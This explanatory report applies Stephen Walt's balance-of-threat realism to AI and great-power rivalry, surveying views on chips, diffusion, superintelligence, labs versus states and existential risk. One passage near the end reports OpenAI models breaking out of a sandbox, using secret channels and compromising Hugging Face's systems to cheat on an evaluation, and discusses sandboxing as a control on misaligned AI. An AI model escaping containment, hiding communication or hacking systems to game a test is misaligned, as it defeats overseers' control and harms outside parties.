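# Stephen Walt's Foreign Policy Columns on Artificial Intelligence and World Politics

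## Who Stephen Walt is, what realism claims, and which columns discuss AI

Stephen M. Walt is an American political scientist, a professor of international affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School, and a columnist for the magazine Foreign Policy. He taught at Princeton and the University of Chicago before Harvard, and was the Kennedy School's academic dean from 2002 to 2006, according to his World Economic Forum biography. His scholarly reputation rests mostly on a theory of why states form alliances, which he published in a 1985 article, "Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power", and expanded in his first book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). *Taming American Power* (2005) is about how other countries respond to American primacy, and *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) is about the American foreign-policy elite. The general public probably knows him best for *The Israel Lobby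 and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), a bestseller he wrote with John Mearsheimer, with whom he has long argued about how much power states want.

There is much less evidence of Walt's views on artificial intelligence. Sixteen of his Foreign Policy columns from July 2024 to June 2026 do not mention AI in their titles or abstracts. This report therefore relies mostly on his general theory of how states respond when another state becomes strong or frightening, and asks what it implies if one state pulls far ahead in AI. The answers are inferences, and nobody should quote them as Walt's own.

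### What realism claims

Walt is a realist. Realists explain world politics mainly by power and by states' need to look after their own security. They start from anarchy, by which they mean the lack of any authority above states that can keep order or enforce agreements, rather than chaos. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and often live in peace for decades, but a state that is attacked has no higher authority to turn to for protection.

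Realism's second premise is that no government can be sure what another intends. Leaders have reasons to hide their plans, and even an honest leader may have a successor with different ones. If states can't rely on anyone to rescue them or be certain of anyone's promises, each has to provide for its own safety by arming, finding allies, or both. But weapons bought for defence usually look threatening from across the border, so two states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. Scholars call this problem the security dilemma.

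In an interview with the Fletcher Security Review, Walt defended realism over rival theories largely on its results. He granted that realism "is not perfect" and that other perspectives contribute something, but thought it had "a much better track record in explaining how countries behaved". He also liked its range, saying that realist ideas could explain a lot about empires, city-states and nation-states, and offered accounts of why wars occur, why alliances form and why some states rise and fall.

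If the same few ideas work for both city-states and modern nation-states, they have already held through many inventions, and a realist will want unusually good evidence before agreeing that the next one changes the basics. This is an inference from Walt's reasons for being a realist, and it is only a presumption, because a theory that held through past technologies may not hold for one that is different in kind.

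### How much power is enough

Realists agree that states face anarchy and uncertainty, but they disagree about how a sensible state should respond. Mearsheimer set out one answer, called offensive realism, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that a great power, meaning a state strong enough to shape the security of the whole international system, can never know how much strength it will need in ten or thirty years. Its safest course is to get as much as it can. The best position is hegemony, in which one state is so much stronger than the others in a region or the world that none can seriously challenge it. On this view, great powers keep looking for chances to expand, even when they have no particular quarrel with anyone.

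Defensive realists, including Walt, accept the premises but doubt the conclusion. They argue that seeking hegemony tends to make a state less safe, because other states combine against it. Napoleonic France, Germany in two world wars and imperial Japan all tried and were defeated. A prudent government that knows this history will usually settle for enough power to defend itself. Mearsheimer has a good counterexample in the United States, which achieved hegemony in the Western Hemisphere and has been remarkably secure there ever since. So the disagreement depends largely on the empirical questions of how often such bids succeed and how quickly other states organize to stop them.

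Walt has applied the argument to China. His article "Hedging on Hegemony", which he discussed on The International Security Podcast, holds that offensive realism exaggerates the incentives of states such as China to seek regional hegemony. The United States and China are not destined for war, on this account, and can preserve a peaceful balance of power in East Asia. (The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states, and also their tendency to offset whoever becomes too strong.)

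He may since have become less confident about part of this. The abstract of Walt's *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening* (12 May 2026) says there were always reasons to doubt that Chinese hegemony was a real possibility, "until now". The title of an earlier column, *Asia Is Getting Dangerously Unbalanced* (1 April 2025), suggests a similar concern. A title and a one-sentence abstract are weak evidence, and they don't explain what changed. But the defensive argument always depended on other states balancing against a rising power, so a defensive realist can believe, without changing theories, that a bid for hegemony becomes easier if China's neighbours and the United States fail to balance.

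### Why states balance against threats

Balancing means offsetting a dangerous state by building up one's own strength or by allying with others. In the older theory, states balance against power, so the others should align against the strongest state. In Walt's amended version, balance-of-threat theory, states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest.

Four things make a state threatening. The first is aggregate power, its total resources in people, industry, armed forces and technology. The second is geographic proximity, because nearby states can do harm more easily than distant ones. The third is offensive capability, the capacity to seize territory or otherwise coerce others without intolerable losses. A rich country may have little of it. The fourth is perceived aggressive intentions, because governments act on what they believe about their neighbours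 and may be wrong.

The founding of NATO shows the difference. In April 1949 ten European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty with Canada and the United States. The United States then had by far the largest economy in the world and was the only country with nuclear weapons; the Soviet Union did not test one until August. If states simply balanced against the strongest, Western Europe should have been looking for ways to restrain Washington. It allied with Washington instead. Here is how the two powers looked from Western Europe at the time, under Walt's four headings:

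| Source of threat | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Largest economy; only nuclear power | Very large, but poorer and badly damaged by the war |
| Geographic proximity | Across an ocean | Troops in eastern Germany |
| Offensive capability | Atomic bombers, but few soldiers in Europe | A large army, well placed to move west |
| Perceived aggressive intentions | Low; Marshall Plan aid was arriving | High after the 1948 communist coup in Prague and the blockade of Berlin |

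The United States leads on the first row and the Soviet Union on the other three, and Western Europe balanced against the Soviet Union.

A defender of the older theory can reply that what mattered was the power to invade Western Europe, and the Soviet Union had more of it. That's fair, but the reply already relies on distance and offensive capability, two of the factors Walt added. It also leaves out intentions, and it's hard to explain what happened in 1949 without the coup in Prague and the blockade of Berlin.

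Some states bandwagon, meaning they side with a threatening state in the hope that it will leave them alone. Walt considers this less common than balancing. Very weak states are more likely to do it, especially if they are next to the threatening power and have no allies who could arrive in time.

The theory's extra realism makes it harder to use for forecasting, which I consider a real limitation. Its four factors have no fixed weights, and intentions are the hardest of them to judge. It is much easier to find evidence that an alliance's members felt threatened after it has formed than to predict the alliance beforehand, which requires knowing how governments will interpret one another.

 

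Walt applied the theory again in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (23 January 2026). For about a century, he writes, America's rise was a partial exception to the old balance-of-power theory, because few states joined forces against it despite its enormous strength. Most major and medium powers saw it as a valuable ally. He now asks whether "formerly friendly states" are starting to balance against "a rogue America", and says that any such shift would be entirely the fault of the Trump administration's short-sightedness and the president's predatory impulses. Other states had come to see America's intentions differently, which on Walt's theory can be enough to make them balance against it, even though its power had not suddenly grown and its distance from Europe had not changed.

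### Which columns discuss AI

Judging by their titles and abstracts, none of the sixteen Walt columns from July 2024 to June 2026 is about AI. Most are about Donald Trump's foreign policy and American power. The earliest is *The Trump/Vance Unilateralist Delusion* (24 July 2024), and the latest, *It's Time to Stop Hunting Monsters* (16 June 2026), is about the disastrous history of foreign intervention. *What IR Theory Predicts About Trump 2.0* (3 February 2025) is an academic assessment of the president's foreign policy, and *The United States Is Still Addicted to War* (2 March 2026) is about why every American president ends up in a major military campaign. *Democratic Peace Theory, R.I.P.* (28 October 2025) and *'Collective Security' Is on Life Support* (16 December 2025) discuss standard ideas in international relations.

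The Kennedy School's sixteen entries don't identify a column on AI, but Walt may well have written one. The World Economic Forum's biography describes his column as weekly, in which case sixteen pieces are a small fraction of two years' work. Some of the pieces are months apart, and none dates from the second half of 2026. Each entry also has only a title, a date, a one-sentence abstract and a link to the magazine, so a column on Chinese hegemony could discuss AI at length without any sign of it in the entry.

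An older column, *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, is the closest by subject. Foreign Policy published it on 8 November 2021, and the Boston Global Forum (2021) excerpted it a week later. The column predicts that states, rather than large technology companies, will shape the future. The excerpt is about the companies' dependence on governments and does not mention AI. The column belongs with Walt's writing on technology and world politics rather than with his columns on AI.

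One interview should be kept separate from the columns. At the end of 2023, Walt looked back on the year on FP Live, the magazine's interview series, whose regular host is its editor in chief, Ravi Agrawal. Foreign Policy's announcement lists "the rise of artificial intelligence" among the year's themes, alongside wars on two continents and American competition with China, but attributes no view of AI to Walt. The three Walt columns it suggests as further reading are about universities, the war between Israel and Hamas, and things to be thankful for. Foreign Policy's *List of AI articles* also includes the interview, with a summary saying that Walt "explains why countries are accusing America of hypocrisy".

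## Whether AI will change the balance of power and great-power rivalry

AI could be one of the most important technologies ever invented and still leave the balance of power about where it is. Electricity transformed industrial economies, but all the great powers got it within a few decades, so none of them came to dominate the rest because of it. For AI to put one state well ahead of its rivals, and for that to matter politically, four things have to be true:

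1. AI adds a great deal to a state's economic and military strength.
2. The leading state keeps its advantage, instead of losing it through diffusion (the spread of a technology from those who first develop it to other states, firms and users).
3. The leader can turn technical superiority into political influence.
4. Its rivals don't balance against it, or do so too late.

Walt is not known to have answered these questions for AI in any column, and no replies to him on the subject are known. His theory is mostly about the fourth question, and he discusses the third a good deal in his recent writing on American power. The first two depend on the technology, and realism can't settle them. The analysts who address them below were writing about AI rather than answering Walt.

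### How much AI adds to a state's power

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Alex Weisiger, a scholar of international security, thinks AGI would probably give the country that developed it military advantages. He says he can't speak with confidence about how likely AGI is to arrive soon, and he treats the exact nature of the advantages as a further question.

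We can't infer much about the balance of power from the claim that AI strengthens armies without knowing which tasks it helps with. An AI that schedules aircraft maintenance well makes an air force cheaper and lets it fly more. An AI that could reliably find an enemy's nuclear submarines would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which nuclear deterrence depends on. Both are military advantages, but only the second would terrify a nuclear-armed government.

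The answer also depends on how far AI advances, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Segal expects a large effect on geopolitics. Many leaders of the top AI labs believe that scaling laws will continue to hold, meaning that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. If so, Segal writes, superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability in virtually every field) could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics. A realist has no special way to know whether the lab leaders are right.

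The economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. His trilemma is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these goals partly conflict. If a government slows adoption to reassure voters, for instance, its country could build the best model and still gain less from it than China gains from a slightly worse one.

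*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that without dramatic changes in American and European behaviour, the balance of power could shift rapidly towards China and other innovative countries as AI, drones and robots combine into new forms of military power. Its reasons are mostly political. American dysfunction increasingly affects defence procurement, Europeans quarrel over defence-industry cooperation, and the technology sector has used its growing influence to undermine export controls on China and impede large government research programmes.

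If that's right, the first premise could be true and the United States could lead in models, yet the balance of power could still move towards China. This fits well with Walt's theory, in which technology is only one part of aggregate power, and a better model adds to a state's power only as far as its factories and army can use it.

### How long a lead lasts

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe two camps in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One camp expects rivals to copy breakthroughs quickly. The other expects catching up to become slower and costlier, which would give whoever moves first a lasting advantage.

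There are decent reasons for both views. Researchers publish and change jobs, and just knowing that something works saves a follower many failed experiments. Some companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But a state that downloads a model still needs the chips and electricity to run millions of copies of it. And if AI takes over much of AI research, the state with the best models might improve them faster than anyone else.

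In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. It surveyed more than 350 people from around the world, whom it describes as foreign-policy leaders with knowledge of AI, security studies, governance, civil society and law. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI (the most advanced AI of the day) and how coherent the governance of AI would be in 2035.

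Respondents split almost evenly on how concentrated AI capability would be. Forty-six percent expected two or three actors to be capable of developing frontier models, while 54 percent expected the capability to spread to dozens of states and nonstate actors. Only 10 percent gave a score from forty to sixty, so the average answer would reflect few respondents' views. The Council suggests that respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, or may mean different things by diffusion. They agreed much more about governance. Over 80 percent scored its coherence below fifty, and the mean was 32.

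The survey also asked what would change the forecast. More than 65 percent of respondents said a major open-source release would spread frontier capabilities, and as many said the same of a coalition of Global South countries pooling computing power. More than 60 percent said these capabilities would become more concentrated if a government nationalized a frontier lab or a serious accident occurred, and 53 percent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. The Council found the last result somewhat unexpected because the two countries already compete fiercely. It guesses that in a conflict both would invest more and guard their advances more tightly. Realists should be less surprised, since frightened states usually arm and keep secrets.

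The survey is weaker evidence about the balance of power than its title suggests, because the actors it counts can be companies. If three labs can build frontier models in 2035, that counts as concentration whether all three are American or one is Chinese. In the first case the United States has a commanding lead, and in the second there are two AI powers, much as there are now.

The gap between American and Chinese models is currently small. The strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. In its introduction to a podcast on the race, the Center for the National Interest puts the Chinese models ahead "by some measures" but gives no figures. The claim is plausible if the comparison is with other open-weight models, but much less so at the frontier, where the leading American labs also have stronger unreleased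 models.

America's advantage in chips looks sturdier. *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a digest on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises an October 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, historian Niall Ferguson and Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen. According to the digest, they see the United States and China as near mirror images. The United States has the most advanced chips and models but an ageing electricity grid and too few minerals, while China has plenty of power and strong manufacturing but lacks cutting-edge chips. If they are right, a lot depends on whether the United States can build power stations and transmission lines faster than China can learn to make chips.

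Money could also run short. Schmidt and colleagues propose their own trilemma, in which a great power can afford two of technological leadership, global strategic commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to afford all three. The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, slightly more than the roughly $874 billion it spent on defence. China pays for its AI through state banks and debt, so it has a similar problem.

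Washington is trying to protect its advantage in chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on AI and semiconductors. In the Foreign Policy analysis *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) calls them the most serious effort to close the existing loopholes, but argues that significant ones remain. Remote access, which the new rules address, is one reason such controls are hard to enforce. A company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country's data centre.

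So the second premise looks doubtful for models and considerably more plausible for computing power.

### Turning a lead into influence

Schmidt and colleagues think AI produces influence almost automatically. They describe the United States and China as building AI empires, because any other country that wants advanced AI has to rely on their models, cloud services and hardware. This dependence can arise without either country forming an alliance or coercing anyone.

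*The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), Walt's essay in Foreign Affairs, examines what happens when a state exploits such dependence. It describes the grand strategy of Donald Trump's second term as "predatory hegemony", which aims to use America's position to extract concessions, tribute and deference from allies and adversaries alike. Walt grants that the strategy may work for a time, given the country's considerable assets and geographic advantages, but he considers it "doomed to fail" in the long run. He argues that there are now several competing great powers, including China as "an economic and military peer", and that this gives other states ways to depend less on the United States.

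That argument is about American power in general. If it also holds for AI, a leading country that overcharges for access, or keeps threatening to cut it off, gives its customers a reason to go elsewhere. A freely downloadable Chinese model that is only some months behind would be good enough for many of them.

But the argument holds only if buyers have a second supplier. They have one for models but not yet for the most advanced chips, which come mainly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Schmidt and colleagues regard TSMC as irreplaceable for now. A government that wants to train its own frontier model could resent its dependence on American-designed, Taiwanese-made chips for years without being able to do much about it. Even if Walt is right about the long run, the leading country could still have a decade of leverage.

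Military superiority can also be hard to use. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs, a far clearer lead than any country has in AI, but this did not prevent the communist coup in Prague or the blockade of Berlin. The monopoly probably helped deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but a threat to destroy Moscow over a change of government in Czechoslovakia would have been hard to believe. An AI lead might be easier to use, because the leading country can withhold chips or cloud services without starting a war. But it would then face the problem Walt describes, that customers learn to do without them.

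### How Walt judges the rivalry with China

Walt's own research addresses whether rivals balance in time. His article "Hedging on Hegemony" focuses on whether a Chinese bid for hegemony in East Asia is feasible, according to the host of The International Security Podcast, who interviewed him. Feasibility matters to a defensive realist because even a China that wanted to dominate its region would have little incentive to try if its neighbours and the United States would stop it.

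His 2026 columns give some reason to doubt that they would. The January column in Foreign Policy, about balancing against the United States, quotes a Davos speech by Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, who said that the countries between the great powers could compete with each other for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact". According to the column's abstract, nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to Trump's threats. Walt's column on Chinese hegemony, published four months later, suggests that the old reasons for doubting it may no longer hold.

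These two concerns are connected, although this is an inference that Walt may not share. Allies busy protecting themselves from Washington have less attention and money for containing China. A "third path" could weaken the American coalition in Asia without producing another that could stop Beijing.

None of this requires AI. The January column bases its case on threats, geography and perceived intentions, and neither the abstract of the May column nor the podcast's summary of "Hedging on Hegemony" mentions AI. Under Walt's theory, changes in alliances alone could greatly alter the balance between the United States and China, even if neither country's technology changed.

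AI could, however, make it harder to balance through alliances, which work partly by adding up their members' strength. In the Second World War, the Allies' combined divisions, ships and factories greatly exceeded those of Germany and Japan. But if three allies' best AI models are each a year behind, the alliance's best model is still a year behind. The allies can pool chips, electricity, money and engineers to train a better one, which is presumably why so many of the Council's respondents thought a computing coalition would spread capabilities. But they would have to agree on who hosts the model and who controls it in a crisis. Many middle powers will find it easier to line up with one of the two leaders, which is more or less the choice Carney wants them to avoid.

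### A two-year American lead in military AI

Suppose the United States gets two years ahead of China in military AI, so that in 2027 its forces use systems that Chinese forces won't have until 2029. This example applies Walt's theory but doesn't report anything he has said. The lead would be much larger than the current gap between the two countries' public models. It would also be harder to achieve than a two-year lead in a laboratory, because armed forces have to buy the systems, test them and train people to use them. The example uses Japan as the American ally.

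Aggregate power would change least. The United States and China would have the same populations and factories, and nearly the same ships. Walt already calls China a military peer, and two years of better software wouldn't obviously change that. If the same AI also made the American economy grow much faster, aggregate power would shift, and both China and Japan would have to reckon with a stronger United States.

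Geographic proximity would hardly change either. Japan would still be close to China and an ocean away from the American mainland. American bases in Japan and Guam already make the United States seem closer to Beijing than it is. Cyberattacks are the exception, because they work at any distance. A large American lead in cyberattack capability would, in effect, bring the United States closer to every country, including its allies.

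An American lead in AI would matter most for offensive capability. Chinese planners would want to know whether American AI could find their mobile missile launchers and submarines fast enough to destroy them in a first strike. They could be alarmed even if they thought this unlikely, because being wrong once could leave them without a nuclear deterrent. Japanese leaders would see the same capability mostly as protection, though they might worry that an overconfident American president would start a war that reached Japan first.

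Perceived intentions also matter. Many officials in Beijing already suspect that Washington wants to hold China down, and they can point to the chip controls as evidence. American officials could say that the new systems were purely defensive, but inspectors would find this harder to verify than a count of missiles, because the same software may be able to guide an interceptor or plan an attack. Japan's view would depend on how Washington behaved. If the United States shared the technology, or at least used it reliably on Japan's behalf, Japan would find the American lead reassuring. If the United States demanded payment for every use, Japan would start to resemble one of the states in Walt's January column.

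Walt's theory predicts fairly clearly that China would balance against the United States. It would spend more on its own AI, try to steal American designs, and probably move closer to Russia. It might also build more warheads and decoys, a relatively cheap way to counter a system that is good at finding targets.

The theory is less clear about whether China would wait. If Beijing expected to catch up by 2029, it would lose little by waiting. If it expected the American lead to keep growing and its own position to worsen every year, an attack on Taiwan might look better now than later. Schmidt and colleagues already treat Taiwan's chip industry as a possible cause of war. Mearsheimer's theory implies that Washington should press its advantage while it has one. Defensive realism suggests more restraint, on the grounds that two years of superiority would not be worth facing a more frightened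 and better-armed China afterwards.

Japan would probably stay in the alliance, ask for access to the American systems, and build some of its own in case that access ended. Walt would call this balancing rather than bandwagoning, because Japan would be siding with the United States against the state it finds more threatening. Canada would have a harder decision. It is also an American ally, but it shares a long land border with the United States, is far from China, and has heard Trump talk about making it the fifty-first state. Proximity and perceived intentions would both make the American lead look more threatening to Canada than to Japan.

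## Whether AI will change the nature of international politics

Between 1900 and 1950 the ranking of the great powers changed almost completely. Austria-Hungary disappeared, Germany and Japan suffered crushing defeats, Britain ran short of money and began giving up its empire, and the United States and the Soviet Union became the strongest powers. But the international system worked in much the same way. The new leaders armed, collected allies and assumed the worst about each other, much as the old ones had.

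AI could shift power in this way, or it could change the system itself. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes a changing balance of power from "an evolving character of power". The latter is a change in what power consists of, such as chips and models instead of coal and battleships. That alone doesn't change the system, since the great powers feared each other throughout the shifts from coal to oil to uranium. The system would change only if at least one of the realists' basic premises stopped being true: that no authority stands above states, that states are the main actors, and that states fear one another most.

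Walt is not known to have written about whether AI could change the nature of international politics, compared it with nuclear weapons, or discussed losing control of it. He came closest in his 2021 column on large technology companies, which considers whether states will remain the main actors.

### The nuclear precedent

Other writers do compare AI with nuclear weapons. Chakravorti (2026) argues in Foreign Policy that nuclear weapons are a better parallel than electrification or the Industrial Revolution, because they created similar systemic risks and a similar need for coordination, and their early years were also marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

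If nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI's effects, the precedent is fairly encouraging for realists. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz published "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State". *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) recounts that Herz thought a hard shell of impermeability had defined the modern state, and that air power and nuclear weapons had dissolved it. But the United Nations has grown from 82 members that year to 193 now. Nuclear weapons probably helped to prevent a third world war, but the United States and the Soviet Union still raced to build arms, recruited allies and backed opposite sides in other people's wars.

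But governments built and owned the bombs, and a bomb does nothing until someone launches it. We can't safely assume either of these things about AI. *Tech-tonic shift*, in India's World, argues that AI is unique because no earlier invention has mimicked and augmented human intelligence in the same way.

A different worry is that realists could explain away any outcome. *A tale of two realisms*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, considers this charge against Walt but doubts that it is fair. Walt has argued in his columns that realism can explain issues it used to ignore, such as public health, and critics could call that an ad hoc patch on a theory in trouble. The post isn't about AI, but a realist could explain away AI's effects in the same way, by quietly redefining "state" or "anarchy" whenever events contradicted the theory. Realists can best guard against this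 by saying beforehand what would show that the theory had failed.

### If one state dominates permanently

China could hope to catch up if the United States were two years ahead in military AI, but not if a rival built superintelligence and used it to stop anyone else from ever building it.

Dominance alone wouldn't end anarchy. The United States has dominated the Western Hemisphere for over a century, but Ecuador and Peru still fought a border war in 1995. For the premise to fail, the leading state would have to settle disputes, enforce agreements and disarm anyone who resists throughout the world, as governments do at home, and keep doing so indefinitely. A realist would see a world empire that collapsed after eighty years as only a long interruption of anarchy.

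Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. To break it, the leading state would need to find nearly all of its rivals' missiles and submarines, or stop the warheads in flight, and be confident that it could, because a single missed submarine might destroy several of its cities.

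The rivals of a state approaching permanent supremacy would also see the danger coming, and it could say little to reassure them, because once supreme it could break any earlier promise without punishment. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem. A government that expects to lose its independence for good has a much stronger reason to bomb or sabotage data centres now than one that expects to be behind for a year or two. So a realist can reasonably doubt that any state would achieve permanent dominance, though the attempt could be extremely dangerous.

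Walt's argument that predatory hegemony fails in the long run doesn't help much here, because it depends on states having other great powers to turn to. In this case, none of those powers could compete any longer.

History offers another reason for doubt. In the essay that Huxiu summarised, Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen write that challengers and invaders alone have rarely brought down an empire, and that empires more often exhausted their resources holding vast territories together. But AI might weaken this pattern, because an empire could become cheap to run if machines did most of the policing, administration and production.

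This assumes that superintelligence arrives and works in war. Segal stresses that it "is not a given" and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, warns that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in combat, partly because war is rare and unpredictable. AI has improved a lot since then, and a superintelligence might need far less practice than the systems Lindsay considered. But it would still have no experience of taking over the world, and its opponents would be trying hard to hide information from it.

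If a state managed it anyway, realists could correctly say that this did not refute their theory, because the theory was only ever about politics under anarchy. But it would then explain only past politics.

### If companies have capabilities that governments lack

Segal writes that private labs increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach. Part of that power is knowledge, since the frontier labs have most of the ability to build new models and most of the understanding of those models' strengths and weaknesses. A government that wants to know whether a new model could hack its banks may have to ask the company that made it.

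However, a company can know more than its government without being its equal. Aircraft manufacturers have long known more about aircraft than defence ministries do. For the premise to fail, a company would have to defy its own government on something the government cared about a great deal, and get away with it. To do that, it would need to protect its buildings, staff and electricity supply from the government's police and soldiers.

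In his 2021 column, Walt argues that states will prevail over technology companies because the companies depend on governments. He was writing about technology companies in general, but AI has probably increased that dependence in one respect, because a frontier lab needs enormous data centres that it can't move abroad to escape a regulator. Lindsay observes that AI companies submit to the rule of law. He was contrasting commerce with war, but his observation also supports Walt's argument, since these companies need courts to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

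The East India Company shows that a company can become something like a state. In the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India and had an army of roughly 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's. But it held its charter from the British state, which kept tightening its control over the company and took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion in India. The company also did little to change how international politics worked, since it made alliances and fought wars as the states around it did.

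If an AI company did become strong enough to defy Washington, a realist could treat it as another armed organisation that looks after its own security. Walt already applies realism to empires and city-states, so he could presumably apply it to such a company too. States would no longer be the only main actors, but anarchy and mutual fear would persist.

Companies are much more likely to gain leverage without open defiance. Segal warns that if policymakers politicise their relationship with the labs or overstep it, they will slow innovation and erode international trust in American technology. If the government seized a lab and half the researchers resigned, it would own the current models but might struggle to produce the next ones. That risk gives the company bargaining power, but mostly because Washington is afraid of falling behind China. Without that fear, it could treat the labs much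 more harshly. So this part of the companies' power depends on the rivalry between states that realists emphasise.

Small countries have less control over AI companies because most have no frontier lab to regulate or seize. A foreign company could disrupt such a country's economy by changing its terms of service. But the companies may not have final authority even there. Schmidt and colleagues describe Washington and Beijing as the powers in control, while noting that a few American and Chinese firms dominate frontier AI.

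### If an AI system threatens every state

In September 2026 a public argument broke out over the odds that AI will destroy humanity. Gunitsky, a political scientist, collected some of the estimates: 10 percent from Anthropic's alignment science lead, 10 to 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls these "insanely high percentages" but distrusts their precision. Nobody can calculate a frequency from past AI catastrophes, so the numbers only reflect how confident someone feels. He still thinks that even tiny odds would deserve attention, and complains that almost nobody in his field has asked how such a threat affects global politics.

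One scholar who did ask was Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, a year after finishing his doctorate at the University of Toronto. Gunitsky served on his dissertation committee. Sears argued that man-made existential threats, including nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI, have materially transformed international politics. He called the new condition "survival interdependence", meaning that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it. He proposed "existential security" as a third frame alongside national security and human security. He also argued that governments can make existential threats worse by treating them as matters of national security.

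This could happen with AI. If the United States and China each skipped six months of safety testing to stay ahead of the other, neither would gain an advantage, and both would be more exposed to a system that neither fully controls.

This does not by itself refute realism, because Sears's argument is mainly about what endangers states, while the realist premise is about what states fear. A danger they didn't recognise might leave the premise intact even if it killed everyone. The premise would fail if governments came to fear AI more than one another and acted on that fear.

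Walt's balance-of-threat theory can be stretched to cover an AI system that is itself a threat, though he is not known to have done so. If states balance against whatever threatens them most, and that is an AI system, the United States and China should join forces against it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany in 1941. But both would have to see the AI as the enemy. If a system made in California attacked Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing would probably suspect Washington first. Chinese officials already worry about both the United States and AI itself. Gunitsky notes that China's state security minister wrote about the risks American AI poses to Chinese infrastructure while the country's internet regulator was warning about frontier models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them.

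Governments might also find that their usual methods don't work on AI. Nuclear deterrence works because every country has something to lose, and Gunitsky asks what a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) would have to lose, since it has no cities, population or territory. Threatening to switch it off would deter it only if it expected the punishment and cared about its own survival, and anyone can copy a model's weights to another server. It's hard to see what threat would have stopped the OpenAI models in his example, which in July 2026 broke out of a sandbox, communicated over secret channels and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

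Gunitsky prefers a comparison with civil-military relations. A civilian government needs an army strong enough to fight, but an army that strong could also overthrow it. Autocrats who fear a coup therefore promote loyal officers over competent ones, split up the command and keep units from sharing information, which makes their armies fight less well. Gunitsky sees safety measures such as sandboxing as the AI equivalent, because they work by limiting what the system can do.

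The analogy is imperfect because generals have families and pensions, and they aren't vastly more intelligent than the ministers they answer to. But it gives realists their best reply. Just as an autocrat with a hostile neighbour can't weaken the army too much, a government in an AI race can't limit its systems too much if its rival won't do the same. International politics could therefore stay the same even if AI threatens everyone, with each government taking more risks with AI because it fears the others.

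Some writers reject the hard case itself. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* calls it improbable that a rogue AI will turn on humankind, and treats the politics and financing of big technology companies as the greater concern. The July incident shows that AI systems can attack outsiders without orders, but such an attack falls far short of a threat to every state.

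Whether AI changes the nature of international politics depends largely on whether people keep making the decisions. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that countries should still have some stability if the major actors are human, even if AI advises them. If AI instead became a practically independent set of political, diplomatic and military entities, a "new, uncharted disequilibrium" would replace the balance of power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people are likely to remain the main source of nuclear danger for now.

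Cooperation between the United States and China wouldn't show that the realists were wrong. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. A model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether its developers work in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Singer thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious, but warns that rules limited to what both sides can agree on today could soon be obsolete. Schmidt and colleagues suggest restricting models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, and setting thresholds for release, though they admit monitoring would be difficult.

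Realists can accept all of this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Much better evidence against the premise would be a government knowingly letting its rival pull ahead in AI because it thought racing was more dangerous.

### Whether anyone can test these ideas yet

In *International relations has a problem with the future*, the political scientist Farrell (2026) calls the conventional approach of testing possible futures against each other "a hopeless endeavor in the early stages of a possible transition". He argues that the feedback loops that drive such changes are destabilising and hard to predict, drawing on *System Effects*, in which Robert Jervis tried to bring complexity science into the study of international affairs. Farrell is writing about the crisis in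 global affairs under the second Trump administration rather than about AI.

AI could easily produce loops of this kind, in which a forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens. If governments believe that the first superintelligence will bring permanent dominance, they will race harder, which makes it more likely that one gets far ahead or that another attacks to prevent it.

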